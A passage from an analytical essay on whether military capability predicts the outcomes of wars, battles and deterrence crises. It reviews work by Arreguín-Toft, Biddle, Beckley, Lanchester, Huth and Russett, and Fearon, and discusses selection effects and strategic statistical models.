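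The data fit this pattern. The strong side won 76% of same-approach conflicts, but the weak side won 63% of opposite-approach conflicts. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Opposite-approach conflicts also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years, compared with 2.7 for same-approach conflicts.

But his figures also imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 of 170 conflicts. The weak side won about 14 of those and about 36 of the other 148. Most upsets therefore happened in conflicts where his theory predicts that the strong side will win. Always predicting a win for the stronger side would be right in 71% of the conflicts, and using his rule would raise this to about 74%.

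The theory explains little of the trend either. Opposite-approach conflicts rose from 6% of the total in 1800–1849 to 22% after 1950. If the strong side's success rate in each type of conflict had stayed the same, this change would have lowered its overall success rate by about six percentage points, far less than the 39-point fall in the table. Arreguín-Toft mentions other possible causes, including the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism after the Second World War, both of which would have made occupation harder.

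Patricia Sullivan (2007) looks instead at what the strong side is trying to achieve. An army can seize territory without the enemy's consent, but changing a government's policy requires that government to comply, and a determined government may hold out through enormous losses. In Sullivan's account, strong states are more likely to fail when they need compliance, because before the war they can measure an opponent's military strength but can only guess how much loss it will tolerate.

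The Vietnam War as a whole fits all three explanations, so it can't show which one is right. North Vietnam had more at stake, guerrillas fought in the South, and the United States wanted Hanoi to stop supporting them, not to conquer the North. Comparing parts of the war is more informative. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the American side was about 53 times as powerful. It lost the bombing campaign of 1965–68, which aimed to break the North's will, but it usually destroyed the enemy's regular units in pitched battles. The power gap was the same in both cases, and the stakes were roughly the same. Arreguín-Toft takes the contrast as evidence for the strategy explanation, but it fits Sullivan's explanation equally well, because only the bombing needed Hanoi's compliance to succeed.

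Afghanistan is similarly ambiguous. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs 2023) puts the American advantage over Afghanistan in 2001 at nearly 35 to 1 by CINC. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Kabul within weeks, but failed over the next two decades to secure a government that could survive without American support. The aim had changed from removing a regime to sustaining one, as Sullivan would stress, but the Taliban had also turned to insurgency. Steinback and Childs give more weight to the Taliban's refuge in Pakistan, which American leaders would not invade for fear of destabilizing a nuclear-armed state.

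Israel's record suggests that how well a state fights depends on what it has at stake. Desch notes that Israel did well in 1948 and 1967, when its survival was in question, and badly in Lebanon in 1982 and in the first Palestinian uprising, when it was not. But the type of war could also explain the difference, since the successes were conventional wars and the failures largely were not.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 is harder for both Arreguín-Toft and Sullivan to explain. Russia's CINC score was 0.11 and Japan's was 0.05, giving Russia a capability ratio of 0.69. Both sides fought conventionally for territory, and Russia lost. Steinback and Childs blame distance first. Russia supplied its army over a single-track railway that took 40 to 50 days to cross, and its units in the east were at about 70% of their paper strength. Japan also defeated the Russian Pacific and Baltic fleets separately.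 Steinback and Childs add that Russian soldiers cared little about the war, which fits Mack's argument. An index of national resources includes resources that a state can't get to the battlefield.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, after all of these samples ended, so nobody could have adjusted an index or a theory to fit the war. Steinback and Childs put Ukraine at about 20% of Russia's CINC score and 7% of its GDP. Ukraine had a little under a third of Russia's population. Beckley's formula uses the GDP and population ratios to calculate Ukraine's net resources relative to Russia's.

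| Index | Ukraine as a share of Russia | Russia's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | 20% | 0.83 |
| GDP | 7% | 0.93 |
| Net resources | about 2% | 0.98 |

All three measures would have predicted a Russian victory, Beckley's preferred measure most strongly. With the coefficient from Reiter and Stam's model, a capability ratio of 0.83 raises Russia's chance of winning an otherwise even war from 50% to 89%.

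Russia tried to topple the Ukrainian government and advanced along four main routes, without enough follow-on forces to protect its supply lines. By 8 April it had withdrawn from much of northern Ukraine. In June it took Sievierodonetsk, in the east, after suffering heavy losses in frontal attacks. Ukraine then recaptured large areas around Kharkiv in September and retook the city of Kherson on 11 November. Steinback and Childs, writing soon afterwards, concluded that GDP and CINC had failed spectacularly.

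That judgement came at a high point for Ukraine. In 2025 the war was still going on, and Russia held roughly a fifth of the country. The indices don't forecast how quickly a state will win, so the lack of a quick Russian victory doesn't show they were wrong. Steinback and Childs complain that CINC and GDP assume a fully mobilized economy, but a long war gives the larger economy time to mobilize.

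How the war counts against the indices depends on the coding rule. Arreguín-Toft's rule treats an unfinished war or a stalemate as a defeat for the stronger side. Beckley's test would exclude such a war, as would Reiter and Stam's, so a draw would not lower the indices' published success rates.

The war in Ukraine also fits some of the rival explanations poorly. Both armies have mostly fought conventionally, so Arreguín-Toft's theory implies that Russia should have won quickly. Mack's theory fits better, since Ukraine was fighting for its existence. Support for Sullivan's distinction is mixed, because Russia failed to install a compliant government but did seize and hold territory.

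Foreign help may matter more than any of these. Western states sent Ukraine weapons, training and intelligence, which a comparison of two states' resources leaves out. Reiter and Stam's model includes allies' capability, which has a larger coefficient than the state's own. But under the Correlates of War rules, a country that sends weapons but doesn't fight is not a participant. Steinback and Childs also stress Russia's poor training and outdated doctrine, which reflect skill more than resources.

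### What a capability advantage is worth

In Reiter and Stam's model, extra capability helps most when the sides are close. If other factors favour neither side and the war ends with a winner, a state with a capability ratio of 0.5 has an even chance of victory. That chance rises to 65% at a ratio of 0.6, 77% at 0.7, 87% at 0.8 and 93% at 0.9. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore adds 15 percentage points, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 6.

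At 0.76, roughly where Arreguín-Toft's threshold begins, the model gives the stronger side an 83% chance of winning. In his conflicts, the stronger side won 71% of the time overall and only 49% after 1950. His figures and the model's measure different things, because he includes wars against rebels and counts stalemates as defeats. His count is more relevant to a government that would regard a stalemate as a failure.

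## Technology and skill in battle

Steinback and Childs attributed part of Russia's failure in 2022 to poor training and outdated doctrine, which an index of national resources leaves out. If good soldiers and good weapons let a small army beat a large one, a measure of quality might predict outcomes better than a measure of size. Researchers who study this mostly look at battles, because the result of a war also depends on politics. Their usual measure is the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. At a ratio of 0.5, the attacker suffers one casualty for every two it inflicts.

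A favorable casualty ratio does not guarantee victory. In the Winter War of 1939–40, the Soviet Union suffered more than five casualties for each Finnish one but still gained territory. In the War of Attrition of 1969–70, Egypt suffered about 14 casualties for each Israeli one, and the war ended in a draw.

### Biddle and the modern system

Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts used the best available methods to forecast American casualties. According to *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010), the closest forecast was too high by a factor of three, the next by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. Such models rely heavily on the number and technical quality of troops and weapons, and give little weight to how an army uses them.

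The political scientist Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* is about that omission. *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018), a post by the Dupuy Institute, a research organization that collects data on historical battles, summarizes how he sorted earlier theories. Some explain victory by numbers, some by technology, and some by force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics an army uses. Biddle argues that force employment determines how much an army gains from its numbers and technology.

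Biddle's argument starts from firepower. By 1914, artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal to move large bodies of troops in the open. Armies responded with techniques that Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out and use cover and concealment. Some fire to keep the enemy under cover while others move, and small units manoeuvre on their own initiative. Infantry, armour and artillery work together to make up for one another's weaknesses. On a larger scale, a defender arranges its positions in depth and keeps reserves, while an attacker masses its forces on a narrow part of the front and holds the rest thinly.

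In Biddle's account, the value of better weapons depends on the opponent, because they are much less effective against soldiers who stay hidden than against soldiers in the open. When both armies use the modern system, new weapons change the outcome surprisingly little. When only one does, the other suffers more as weapons improve. The value of numbers also depends on how an army fights, because a large army that exposes itself won't survive long enough to use its size. Biddle's examples are the Iraqis in 1991, who had good equipment but handled it badly, and the North Vietnamese of 1965–72, who were poorly equipped but fought well.

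Some states cannot adopt these techniques. Small units that act independently need junior officers who think for themselves, and a government that fears a coup may not want such officers. Defending in depth also means letting the enemy take some ground at first, which is politically difficult.

### Tests of the argument

Biddle wrote that the standard measures of capability were "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". That is hard to reconcile with Beckley's later count, in which the state with the higher CINC score won 70% of bilateral wars. In 2010, Beckley had accepted that the materially weaker side won about half of all modern wars. The samples differ, and if the stronger side's win rate changes from about 50% to 70% depending on which wars are counted, the lower figure is weak grounds for dismissing material strength.

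Biddle also tested several material indicators on battles and found that they did not predict casualty ratios. Beckley objects that the test was unfair because the indicators measured the quantity of a side's resources, while a casualty ratio measures how well its soldiers fight. There is little reason to expect the larger army to have better soldiers, and a state with plenty of men may choose to accept heavy losses. Russia, for example, sent many soldiers into battle without rifles in both world wars. Beckley quotes a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but then the eleventh Russian shows up. The saying implies that a larger army can win despite losing far more men.

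Biddle's results were mixed when he used territory gained as the outcome. Attackers took less ground when defenders had more troops for the space they held, as one would expect if troop numbers matter.

Testing whether the modern system wins battles requires coding how armies fought, because the failure of material indicators wouldn't show that it does. Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz did this coding in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012) and found that armies that used the modern system more fully were more likely to win. This is the most direct support for Biddle, but Grauer and Horowitz chose decisive battles, which they could identify only by knowing how the war ended, and scored each one only as a victory or a defeat. Their coding of tactics also depends on histories written afterwards, and a historian who knows that an army collapsed is more likely to describe its tactics as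 poor.

Recording only who won also leaves out how much the winner lost. By one account, China won the Lam Son campaign in its 1979 war with Vietnam, but the Vietnamese inflicted such heavy losses that Beijing decided against going on to Hanoi.

Older battles give some further support to the idea that weapons alone decide little. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt 2002) uses battles from 1600 to 1973 to estimate a "military production function", which treats success as the output of material and non-material inputs. It presents its results as contrary to the emphasis on technology in the literature of the time. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and historian, thought that armies had rarely used new weapons to full advantage. In all of military history he counted only six tactical systems that matched weapons and tactics so well that an army won decisively with small losses.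 Alexander's Macedonians and Genghis Khan's Mongols used two of these systems. The count is Dupuy's own judgement, and he did not compare these systems with a sample of failures.

### Economic development and losses in battle

Beckley thinks that researchers looking for the sources of military skill had missed an obvious one, wealth. Rich countries tend to be democratic and well educated, with armies that stay out of politics, so any of these traits could appear to explain victories that wealth caused.

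He gives two reasons why wealth should help. The first is equipment. In 1991, American tank rounds penetrated Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s from up to 3,700 metres, while Iraqi rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage American tanks. The second is training, which wears out equipment. The engines of Soviet T-62 tanks reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its tanks in storage except for special exercises once or twice a year. High defence spending can't easily make up for a weak economy. In the mid-1930s Italy spent more on its armed forces than Britain, France or the United States, but it entered the Second World War with biplanes and 3.5-ton tanks.

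To test this, Beckley used a dataset of 381 battles since 1900 that Biddle and Stephen Long had cleaned up for a 2004 study. He reran their analysis on the 223 battles with complete data, then added each side's income per person. The table converts his coefficients into the change in the attacker's losses for each defender lost, assuming his logarithms are natural. "Three times" compares an attacker at three times the defender's level with one at the same level.

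| Difference between the sides | Without income in the model | With income |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has three times the income per person | – | −38% |
| Attacker has three times the schooling per person | −25% | −6% |
| Attacker is Jewish, defender Muslim | −54% | −16% |
| Attacker has three times the democracy score | +9% | +20% |
| Defender has had fewer recent coups | +49% | +62% |

When the model includes income, the effect of schooling and the Israeli advantage over Arab armies both shrink and lose statistical significance. Democracy is associated with heavier losses, as in Biddle and Long's study, although Reiter and Stam found that democracies fought better. Coups also do lasting damage.

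Losing 38% fewer soldiers is a useful but limited advantage. If an evenly matched attacker would lose 100 soldiers for every 100 the defender lost, an attacker with three times the defender's income would lose about 62 (95% confidence interval 47 to 83). At that rate, in a fight to the last soldier, the poorer side would need 1.6 times as many troops to break even.

Beckley's claim that development is the primary source of effectiveness is stronger than his results support. Adding income raises the share of variation that the model explains only from 42% to 46%. Income is also hard to separate from the other variables in the model. Beckley reports a variance inflation factor of 8.98 for it, just under the conventional warning level of 10, which means that the other variables together predict 89% of the variation in relative income. The estimate of income's effect therefore rests on the remaining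 11%.

Beckley's two alternative measures of development, energy use and steel production per person, become statistically insignificant when he adds the cultural variables, and two of the cultural effects become significant again. He mentions this only in a footnote, but it weakens his case against culture because the result depends on which measure of development he uses.

The 381 battles also lack variety. According to Biddle, they come from 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the twentieth century, and 85% of them involve the United States, Israel or Germany. Relative income barely changes between two battles in the same war, so a hundred battles between the same two armies provide little more evidence about the effect of income than one does. Beckley's result did not change when he limited each pair of states to one battle a month, but when he tried to compare battles only within the same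 pair, he had too few cases to detect an effect. His best check uses different data, on bilateral wars from 1898 to 1987, and again the richer side usually had the better loss-exchange ratio.

Beckley and Biddle may both be right, because practising dispersed manoeuvre takes fuel, ammunition and time, and a rich state can provide more of all three. A researcher would need many poor armies that fought skilfully, or rich ones that fought badly, to tell the two explanations apart, and there have been few. Beckley treats North Vietnam as an exception.

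Even if wealth buys quality, quantity still affects who wins wars. In *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, Henderson and Bayer compared relative capabilities, wealth and democracy as predictors of victory in interstate wars. All three helped, but capabilities had the largest effect, followed by wealth.

### Force ratios and the three-to-one rule

Soldiers' best-known rule about quantity is that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender at the point of attack. In the 1980s this rule was central to a dispute over whether NATO could hold off a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it. The analyst Joshua Epstein criticized it, citing data from Trevor Dupuy, who had looked for historical support for the rule and found none.

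The most influential equations for the value of numbers in battle came from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote about air warfare in 1914. They assume that every soldier can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the numbers of troops and a and b are their killing rates per soldier, then aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. Strength therefore grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to quality. An army of 2,000 that fought 1,000 equally good soldiers to the end would have √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, left. The 1,000 would have to be four times as effective to fight to a draw.

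Lanchester's theory implies that a qualitative edge is a poor substitute for numbers. Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute found no sign of this pattern in 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 or in 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. The relation between numbers and losses looked much the same in both periods, although Lanchester thought that concentrating fire had become more valuable in modern war.

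Lawrence mainly tested what the three-to-one rule implies about casualties. He found three versions of it in military manuals and models, and they contradict one another.

| Source of the rule | Attacker's losses per 100 defenders lost, at odds of 3:1 |
|---|---|
| RAND model, 1992 | 300 |
| US Army manual, 1967 (armour only) | 100 |
| US Army manual, 1958 | 33 |

None of them matched the data. Only one battle in each dataset came near the RAND prediction. Lawrence notes that the Army's figures came from rules for umpiring exercises, and as far as he could tell, nobody had derived them from evidence.

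Beckley's regression produces a similar result, though its battle data come from the same research tradition. An attacker that outnumbers the defender three to one loses about 6% more soldiers per defender than an attacker with equal numbers, with a confidence interval from 9% fewer to 25% more. The 1958 rule implies that the larger attacker would lose 67% fewer soldiers per defender.

Numbers may still matter despite these results. Commanders tend to gather large forces against strong positions and attack weak ones with whatever is at hand, so the averages could hide a real advantage of numbers. The tests also concern casualties, and an attacker may accept heavy ones to take a position. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, thought even the most talented general in modern Europe would find it very difficult to defeat an army twice as large. He could name only two clear exceptions, both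 victories by Frederick the Great. In one of them, at Leuthen, Frederick's 30,000 men beat 80,000 Austrians.

### Counting better aircraft for more

Air forces offer a more direct way to measure technology, because historians sort combat aircraft into generations. Richard Saunders and Mark Souva built a dataset of national air power that weights aircraft by generation, so a modern fighter counts for more than an old one. They link air superiority to battlefield victory.

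The choice of weights can change which side looks stronger. Suppose one state has 300 second-generation fighters and another has 120 fourth-generation fighters. If each aircraft's weight equals its generation, the first state leads by 600 to 480. If the weight doubles with each generation, so that a second-generation fighter counts for 2 and a fourth-generation fighter for 8, the second state leads by 960 to 600. We would need battle records to tell which weighting is better, and there have been few wars between states with modern air forces. The newest aircraft also belong mostly to rich states with well-trained pilots, so their effect is hard to separate from the effects of wealth and training, a problem like the one Beckley found with democracy and education.

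### Mechanized and divided armies

Equipment that helps in one kind of war can hurt in another. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states with more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. They argue that soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their supplies with them have less contact with the population, so they learn less about who the insurgents are. This makes the soldiers more likely to hurt the wrong people and drive others to the rebels.

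Armies became mechanized in the same century that nationalism and modern small arms spread, so a statistical model can't easily separate their effects. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot, did better than the heavily mechanized 4th Infantry Division. That fits their explanation, but two divisions in different areas are weak evidence. The study helps explain why strong states have had less success against weak opponents since 1800, a decline that Arreguín-Toft's theory of strategies mostly left unexplained.

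Lyall's later book, *Divided Armies* (2020), covers conventional wars and seeks to explain poor fighting by how a state treats its own people. He scores each army's inequality by giving every ethnic group in it a value of 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it has violently repressed them, then weighting these values by each group's share of the army. An army with 60% of its soldiers from groups treated as full citizens, 30% from groups facing discrimination and 10% from repressed groups would score (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.25.

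In about 250 wars since 1800, armies with higher scores tended to have worse loss-exchange ratios and more mass desertion and defection. Their commanders were more likely to post units behind the front to shoot soldiers who fled. Lyall's sample is far broader than the one Biddle and Beckley used. His finding fits Biddle's argument, because an officer who expects his men to desert can't let them disperse and act on their own.

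### When a technological edge has counted

The clearest examples of technology bringing victory are against opponents who could neither match the weapons nor hide from them. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim machine guns and modern rifles killed 11,000 Sudanese, who attacked across open ground, and lost 49 men. In the Gulf War, the coalition had better tanks, satellite navigation and airborne radar, and the United States suffered fewer than three casualties for every hundred it inflicted. Beckley attributes this result to the technology, and Biddle to the way it combined with Iraqi mistakes. The tank duels partly support Beckley, because better tactics couldn't entirely have made up for Iraqi shells that bounced off at 500 metres. They also support Biddle, because Iraqi crews whose tanks could be hit from 3,700 metres had failed to hide them.

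Opponents have offset such advantages by changing how they fight. The North Vietnamese dispersed and used cover, and insurgents elsewhere hid among civilians. Others used cheaper weapons, such as the guided missiles that destroyed many Israeli tanks in 1973. Analysts then widely expected the tank to become obsolete, as the battleship had, but its success in 1991 proved them wrong. This suggests that it is hard to judge a new weapon from its first war.

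Rivals can also copy new weapons. The British battleship HMS Dreadnought made older ones obsolete, but Germany had its own version within about three years. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. Beckley argues that copying has since become harder because modern forces depend on networks of sensors, satellites and command centres that only a developed economy can build and maintain. But he warned in 2010 that the American lead might shrink faster than people assumed because so many other countries were becoming richer.

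## Crises short of war and the problem of selection

Most militarized disputes end without a war, so military strength can affect them only through how each government expects a war to go. If the bargaining model is right, those expectations should be enough to get the stronger side better results. Early statistical studies of crises found little evidence that stronger sides did better.

### Resolve against strength

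States that start disputes win them more often than their targets do, whether or not the dispute becomes a war. Maoz (1983), in *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976*, tested whether this is because initiators are stronger or because the more motivated side wins, whatever its strength. In a sample of 164 disputes, Maoz found that outcomes were related to resolve but not to capabilities.

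Maoz's measures favour resolve in the comparison with capability. Capability is based on the resources each side had at the outset, whereas Maoz inferred resolve from how the two sides behaved during the dispute. A government that sees it is losing may stop escalating shortly before it yields, in which case its low resolve score partly reflects its defeat. A strong state can also mobilize and threaten at less risk than a weak one, so behaviour that looks like resolve may be partly due to strength.

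In a study of success in disputes and wars published the same year, Wayman, Singer and Goertz distinguished a state's capabilities from its allocations, the part of its resources it gives to the military. The distinction matters more in a crisis than in a long war, because a crisis may be over in weeks, before a state with large steel mills and a small army can use its industry to build a larger army.

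### Which military balance deterred attack

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett went further in separating kinds of strength. They collected 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which a challenger threatened one state (the protégé) and another state (the defender) warned the challenger off. When Iraq threatened newly independent Kuwait in 1961, for example, Britain was the defender. Researchers call this extended immediate deterrence, extended because the defender is protecting another state and immediate because the challenger has already made a threat. In general deterrence, no threat occurs.

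Huth and Russett counted a crisis as a success if the challenger did not go on to act, which happened in 34 of the 58 crises. Huth then compared three ratios of the defender's and protégé's forces to the challenger's.

| Balance | What it compares | Related to success? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Forces at the point of conflict | Yes |
| Short-term | Troops each side could mobilize within a few months | Yes |
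| Long-term | Overall military and industrial capabilities | No clear effect |

Huth expected this result. In his view, attackers hope for a quick victory and fear a war of attrition, so they look at the forces that could stop a rapid offensive. The long-term balance, which failed to predict outcomes, is the one closest to what CINC measures.

The estimated effects of mobilizable troops and local forces are large but imprecise. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) reports one version of the equation. If the ratios enter it unscaled, a defender with an even chance of success at equal mobilizable troops would have an 85% chance with a two-to-one advantage. The same change in local forces would raise the chance to 78%. But with only 58 cases, the 95% confidence interval for mobilizable troops runs from almost no effect to a 28-fold increase in the odds of success.

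### Why the challenger threatened at all

Fearon noticed something odd about the short-term balance. Governments know roughly how many troops a rival can mobilize before they threaten anyone. If that number decides the outcome, a weak challenger should foresee its retreat and keep quiet. He therefore modelled a crisis as a sequence of four choices:

1. The challenger makes a threat or accepts things as they are.
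2. The defender gives a public warning, for instance by mobilizing, or does not.
3. The challenger acts on its threat or backs off.
4. If the challenger acts, the defender fights or concedes.

Each side in a crisis knows how willing it is to fight but can only estimate the other side's willingness. Threats and warnings give some information about that willingness, because bluffing is risky. A leader who makes a show of force and then retreats loses political support at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost.

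Suppose the defender values the disputed issue at 20, and the challenger believes that the defender's losses from a war could be anything from 0 to 100, with every figure equally likely. The defender will fight rather than concede only if its losses would be below 20, so the challenger puts the chance of resistance at 20%. If the issue is worth 80 to the defender, the chance is 80%.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the challenger and, for simplicity, that the challenger cannot back down after making a threat. If the chance of resistance is 20%, a threat brings an average gain of 80 from concessions and is worthwhile unless the challenger would lose more than 400 in a war. If the chance is 80%, the average gain from concessions is only 20, and a threat is worthwhile only if the challenger would lose less than 25 in a war. Almost any challenger will therefore threaten a defender that probably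 won't fight, but only a challenger that would lose little in a war will threaten one that probably will.

Defenders who look likely to fight receive few challenges, but the challenges they do receive come from unusually determined states that a further warning is unlikely to stop. Because of this selection effect, more credible warnings should fail more often in a sample of crises, even though making a warning more credible would still make it more likely to work in any single crisis.

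A visible military advantage likewise deters all but the more determined challengers from making threats, because it makes resistance more likely and war less attractive to them. But Fearon thinks it also changes what the threats are about. A weak challenger will avoid a strong state's vital interests and make threats over lesser issues, where it doubts that the strong state cares enough to fight. If the strong state turns out to care, the challenger backs down. Fearon expects this choice of issue to outweigh the determination of the remaining challengers, so that strong defenders' warnings succeed more often. He predicts that warnings will succeed less often when there are visible signs of the defender's interest, such as an alliance with the protégé.

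Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, German diplomats thought the United States highly unlikely to resist their gunboats. Germany accepted arbitration after the Americans concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, although Theodore Roosevelt's veiled warnings were not strong evidence that he would go to war. In July 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg apparently thought Russia about as likely to fight as to stay out, and backed Austria's demands on Serbia anyway. Russia's mobilization was a much more credible warning than Roosevelt's, but it failed to deter Germany, which had already accepted the risk that Russia would fight.

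### The deterrence data again

Fearon went back to the 58 crises and divided them by who was involved and what had happened before. The first two rows below come from counting the crises he lists by short-term balance.

| Crises | Number | Defender's warning worked |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term balance above average for the defender | 19 | 84% |
| All others | 39 | 46% |
| Minor power challenges a major power | 20 | 90% |
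| All others | 38 | 42% |
| No earlier crisis between challenger and defender | 18 | 89% |
| At least one earlier crisis | 40 | 45% |

Two of these figures correct slips in the article. Fearon lists 34 crises in the fourth row, which leaves four of the 58 unaccounted for. He also describes the 18 successes in the last row as failures, which would make the total number of successes 38 instead of 34.

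The short-term balance mostly distinguishes crises between major and minor powers from other crises. Fifteen of the 19 crises in which it strongly favoured the defender were challenges by a minor power to a major one, such as Guatemala's threats to Belize, which Britain protected. When Fearon added major-power status to the equation alongside the military balances, only major-power status remained significant. It is hard to believe that Guatemala threatened Belize without knowing that Britain was stronger, and withdrew on finding out. If minor powers regularly made that mistake, they should also have mistakenly resisted challenges from major powers and later backed down, but the data contain only one case of a major power challenging a minor defender, Italy's dispute with Turkey in 1911.

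Fearon argues persuasively that the weaker side knew it was weaker. There is less support for his explanation that these challengers chose issues the defender might not care about. It rests on his reading of the cases, and nobody had scored the importance of each issue without knowing how the crisis ended. Major-power status is also a crude measure of strength, so a success rate of 90% is evidence that very strong states do well even in the crises we can see. Fearon disputes the reason for their success more than the success itself. After 1945, warnings from nuclear-armed defenders also worked more often than warnings from other defenders (12 of 15, against 2 of 9), and he gives the same explanation.

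The predicted reversal is easier to test. Signs before a crisis that the defender really cares about the protégé should correlate with the defender's willingness to fight when deterrence fails, but also with the failure of its warnings.

| Link between defender and protégé | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 failures) | Correlation with the warning working (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
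| Shared border or short stretch of water | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplied | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The correlations change sign for every link except trade, as Fearon predicted. But in a sample of 58, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.26, and every correlation in the right-hand column is smaller than that. In a fuller regression, alliances have a significant negative effect on the success of warnings. However, that model estimates nine effects from only 24 failures, and it implies that an alliance divides the odds of success by more than 1,000. Estimates this extreme are typical when a model has too many variables for a small sample. In the same regression, trade has a significant effect in the direction opposite to the one Fearon predicted, which he treats as an anomaly.

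Selection may also help explain a dispute over the data. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rechecked Huth and Russett's crises and accepted only 10 as genuine attempts at deterrence, with at most two successes. They rejected most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the challenger meant to attack or the defender meant to fight. If Fearon is right, this rule removes the opportunists, who are the challengers most easily deterred, and leaves the determined ones. We should then expect a success rate as low as 20% among the remaining cases, and it would not be evidence that warnings rarely work. Lebow and Stein may still have been right about some of the cases, since a challenger who never intended to attack was not deterred.

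Danilovic later collected new data, designed with selection in mind, on extended immediate deterrence from 1895 to 1985. In *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence*, she treats compromise as a separate outcome between success and failure. She found that more powerful states were less likely to give in, but only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power. That fits the bargaining model, in which strength affects the terms of a settlement.

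### How a large advantage can disappear from the record

Selection affects more than deterrence, and a hypothetical example shows how large the problem can be. In 100 pairs of states with a dispute, one side is far stronger. In 90 of these pairs, the weaker state yields before anyone makes a threat that a coder could record. In the other 10, the weaker state is unusually determined and resists, and it loses half the time. In another 100 pairs, the two sides are almost equal. Fifty of these pairs reach a crisis, which each side wins half the time, and the other 50 settle on even terms.

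| | Lopsided pairs | Even pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Settled without a crisis | 90, on the stronger side's terms | 50, on even terms |
| Reached a crisis | 10 | 50 |
| Crises won by the stronger side | 5 | 25 |
| Stronger side's success in visible crises | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger side gets its way, all pairs | 95% | 50% |

The last row counts an even settlement as half a success. A researcher with a perfect measure of capability and a complete list of crises would conclude that strength makes no difference, even though it nearly doubles a state's chance of getting its way. A larger sample of crises would not correct this error, because it would still omit the cases that never became crises.

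The size of the hidden effect depends on the share of weak states that yield quietly, which nobody has recorded. If 40 of the 100 yield and half of the remaining 60 lose, the stronger side gets its way in 70% of lopsided pairs. If none yield, it gets its way in 50%, the same rate as in the crisis record. Maoz's finding is compatible with any of these possibilities. Selection makes a finding of no effect much weaker evidence against capability, but does not make it evidence for capability. If quiet concessions are used to explain away every such finding, crisis data can't refute the theory that capability matters.

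Selection can also exaggerate the effect of strength, because governments tend to start the disputes they expect to win. A state that gained the same advantage by chance and chose its disputes at random would win less often.

### Putting the choices into the statistics

Adding pairs of states that had no crisis to the data would not by itself solve the selection problem, because most of these pairs had no active dispute and no urgent decision to make. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, an article on conflict forecasting, gives the example that no Indonesian invasion of Bolivia is impending. Counting all such pairs as cases of successful deterrence or quiet submission would be as misleading as leaving them all out. Researchers need to know which states had something to quarrel about, and the usual datasets don't record this.

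The political scientist Curtis Signorino addresses this problem by using the game itself as the statistical model. In an ordinary regression, more capability always pushes the probability of an outcome in the same direction. In a strategic model, the researcher specifies the order of the choices and how capability and other variables can affect the value each state places on each outcome. A random term represents what the researcher cannot observe. The computer then works backwards from the last choice to the first, because each state must estimate what the other will do next.

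In an invented example, a challenger that makes no threat gains nothing, and one that makes a threat gains 2 if the defender concedes. A weak defender fights 30% of the time, and war against it is worth −1 to the challenger, so a threat is worth (0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 1) = 1.1 on average. A strong defender fights 80% of the time, and war against it is worth −3, so a threat is worth (0.2 × 2) − (0.8 × 3) = −2. If the random term has the usual logistic form, the challenger threatens the weak defender 75% of the time and the strong one 12% of the time.

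| | Weak defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per 100 opportunities | 75 | 12 |
| Wars per 100 opportunities | 22 or 23 | 9 or 10 |
| Threats that end in war | 30% | 80% |

Strength reduces the number of wars here but makes each threat more likely to end in one. A regression on crises alone would capture only the last row, while the strategic model can account for all three rows with the same few numbers. However, the model assumes that the researcher has the order of moves right and that states form correct expectations about each other. If a challenger's hidden determination affects both its threat and its later decision to attack, the model must also allow for that, or it will lead to wrong inferences about the cases that reach the later stage, in the way Fearon described.

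Signorino and Tarar (2006) studied extended immediate deterrence with a strategic model, which accounts for the challenger's guess about whether the defender will fight. But immediate deterrence begins only after the challenger has made a threat, so the model cannot recover the threats that a strong defender prevented.

### Bargaining and war effort in one model

Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay built a model that covers both the bargaining in a crisis and the fighting if the bargaining fails. Kenkel and Ramsay (2016), in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, set out an early version. Side A demands a share of the prize. Side B accepts or goes to war, and neither knows exactly how costly the other would find it. In a war, every state on each side decides how much effort to make. A's odds of victory are

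p = (A's effective effort) / (A's effective effort + B's effective effort),

where a state's effective effort is its effort times a multiplier for its military effectiveness. In the 2016 version, the multiplier depends on GDP, population and military quality. The cost of effort depends on how democratic the state is and how much it imports.

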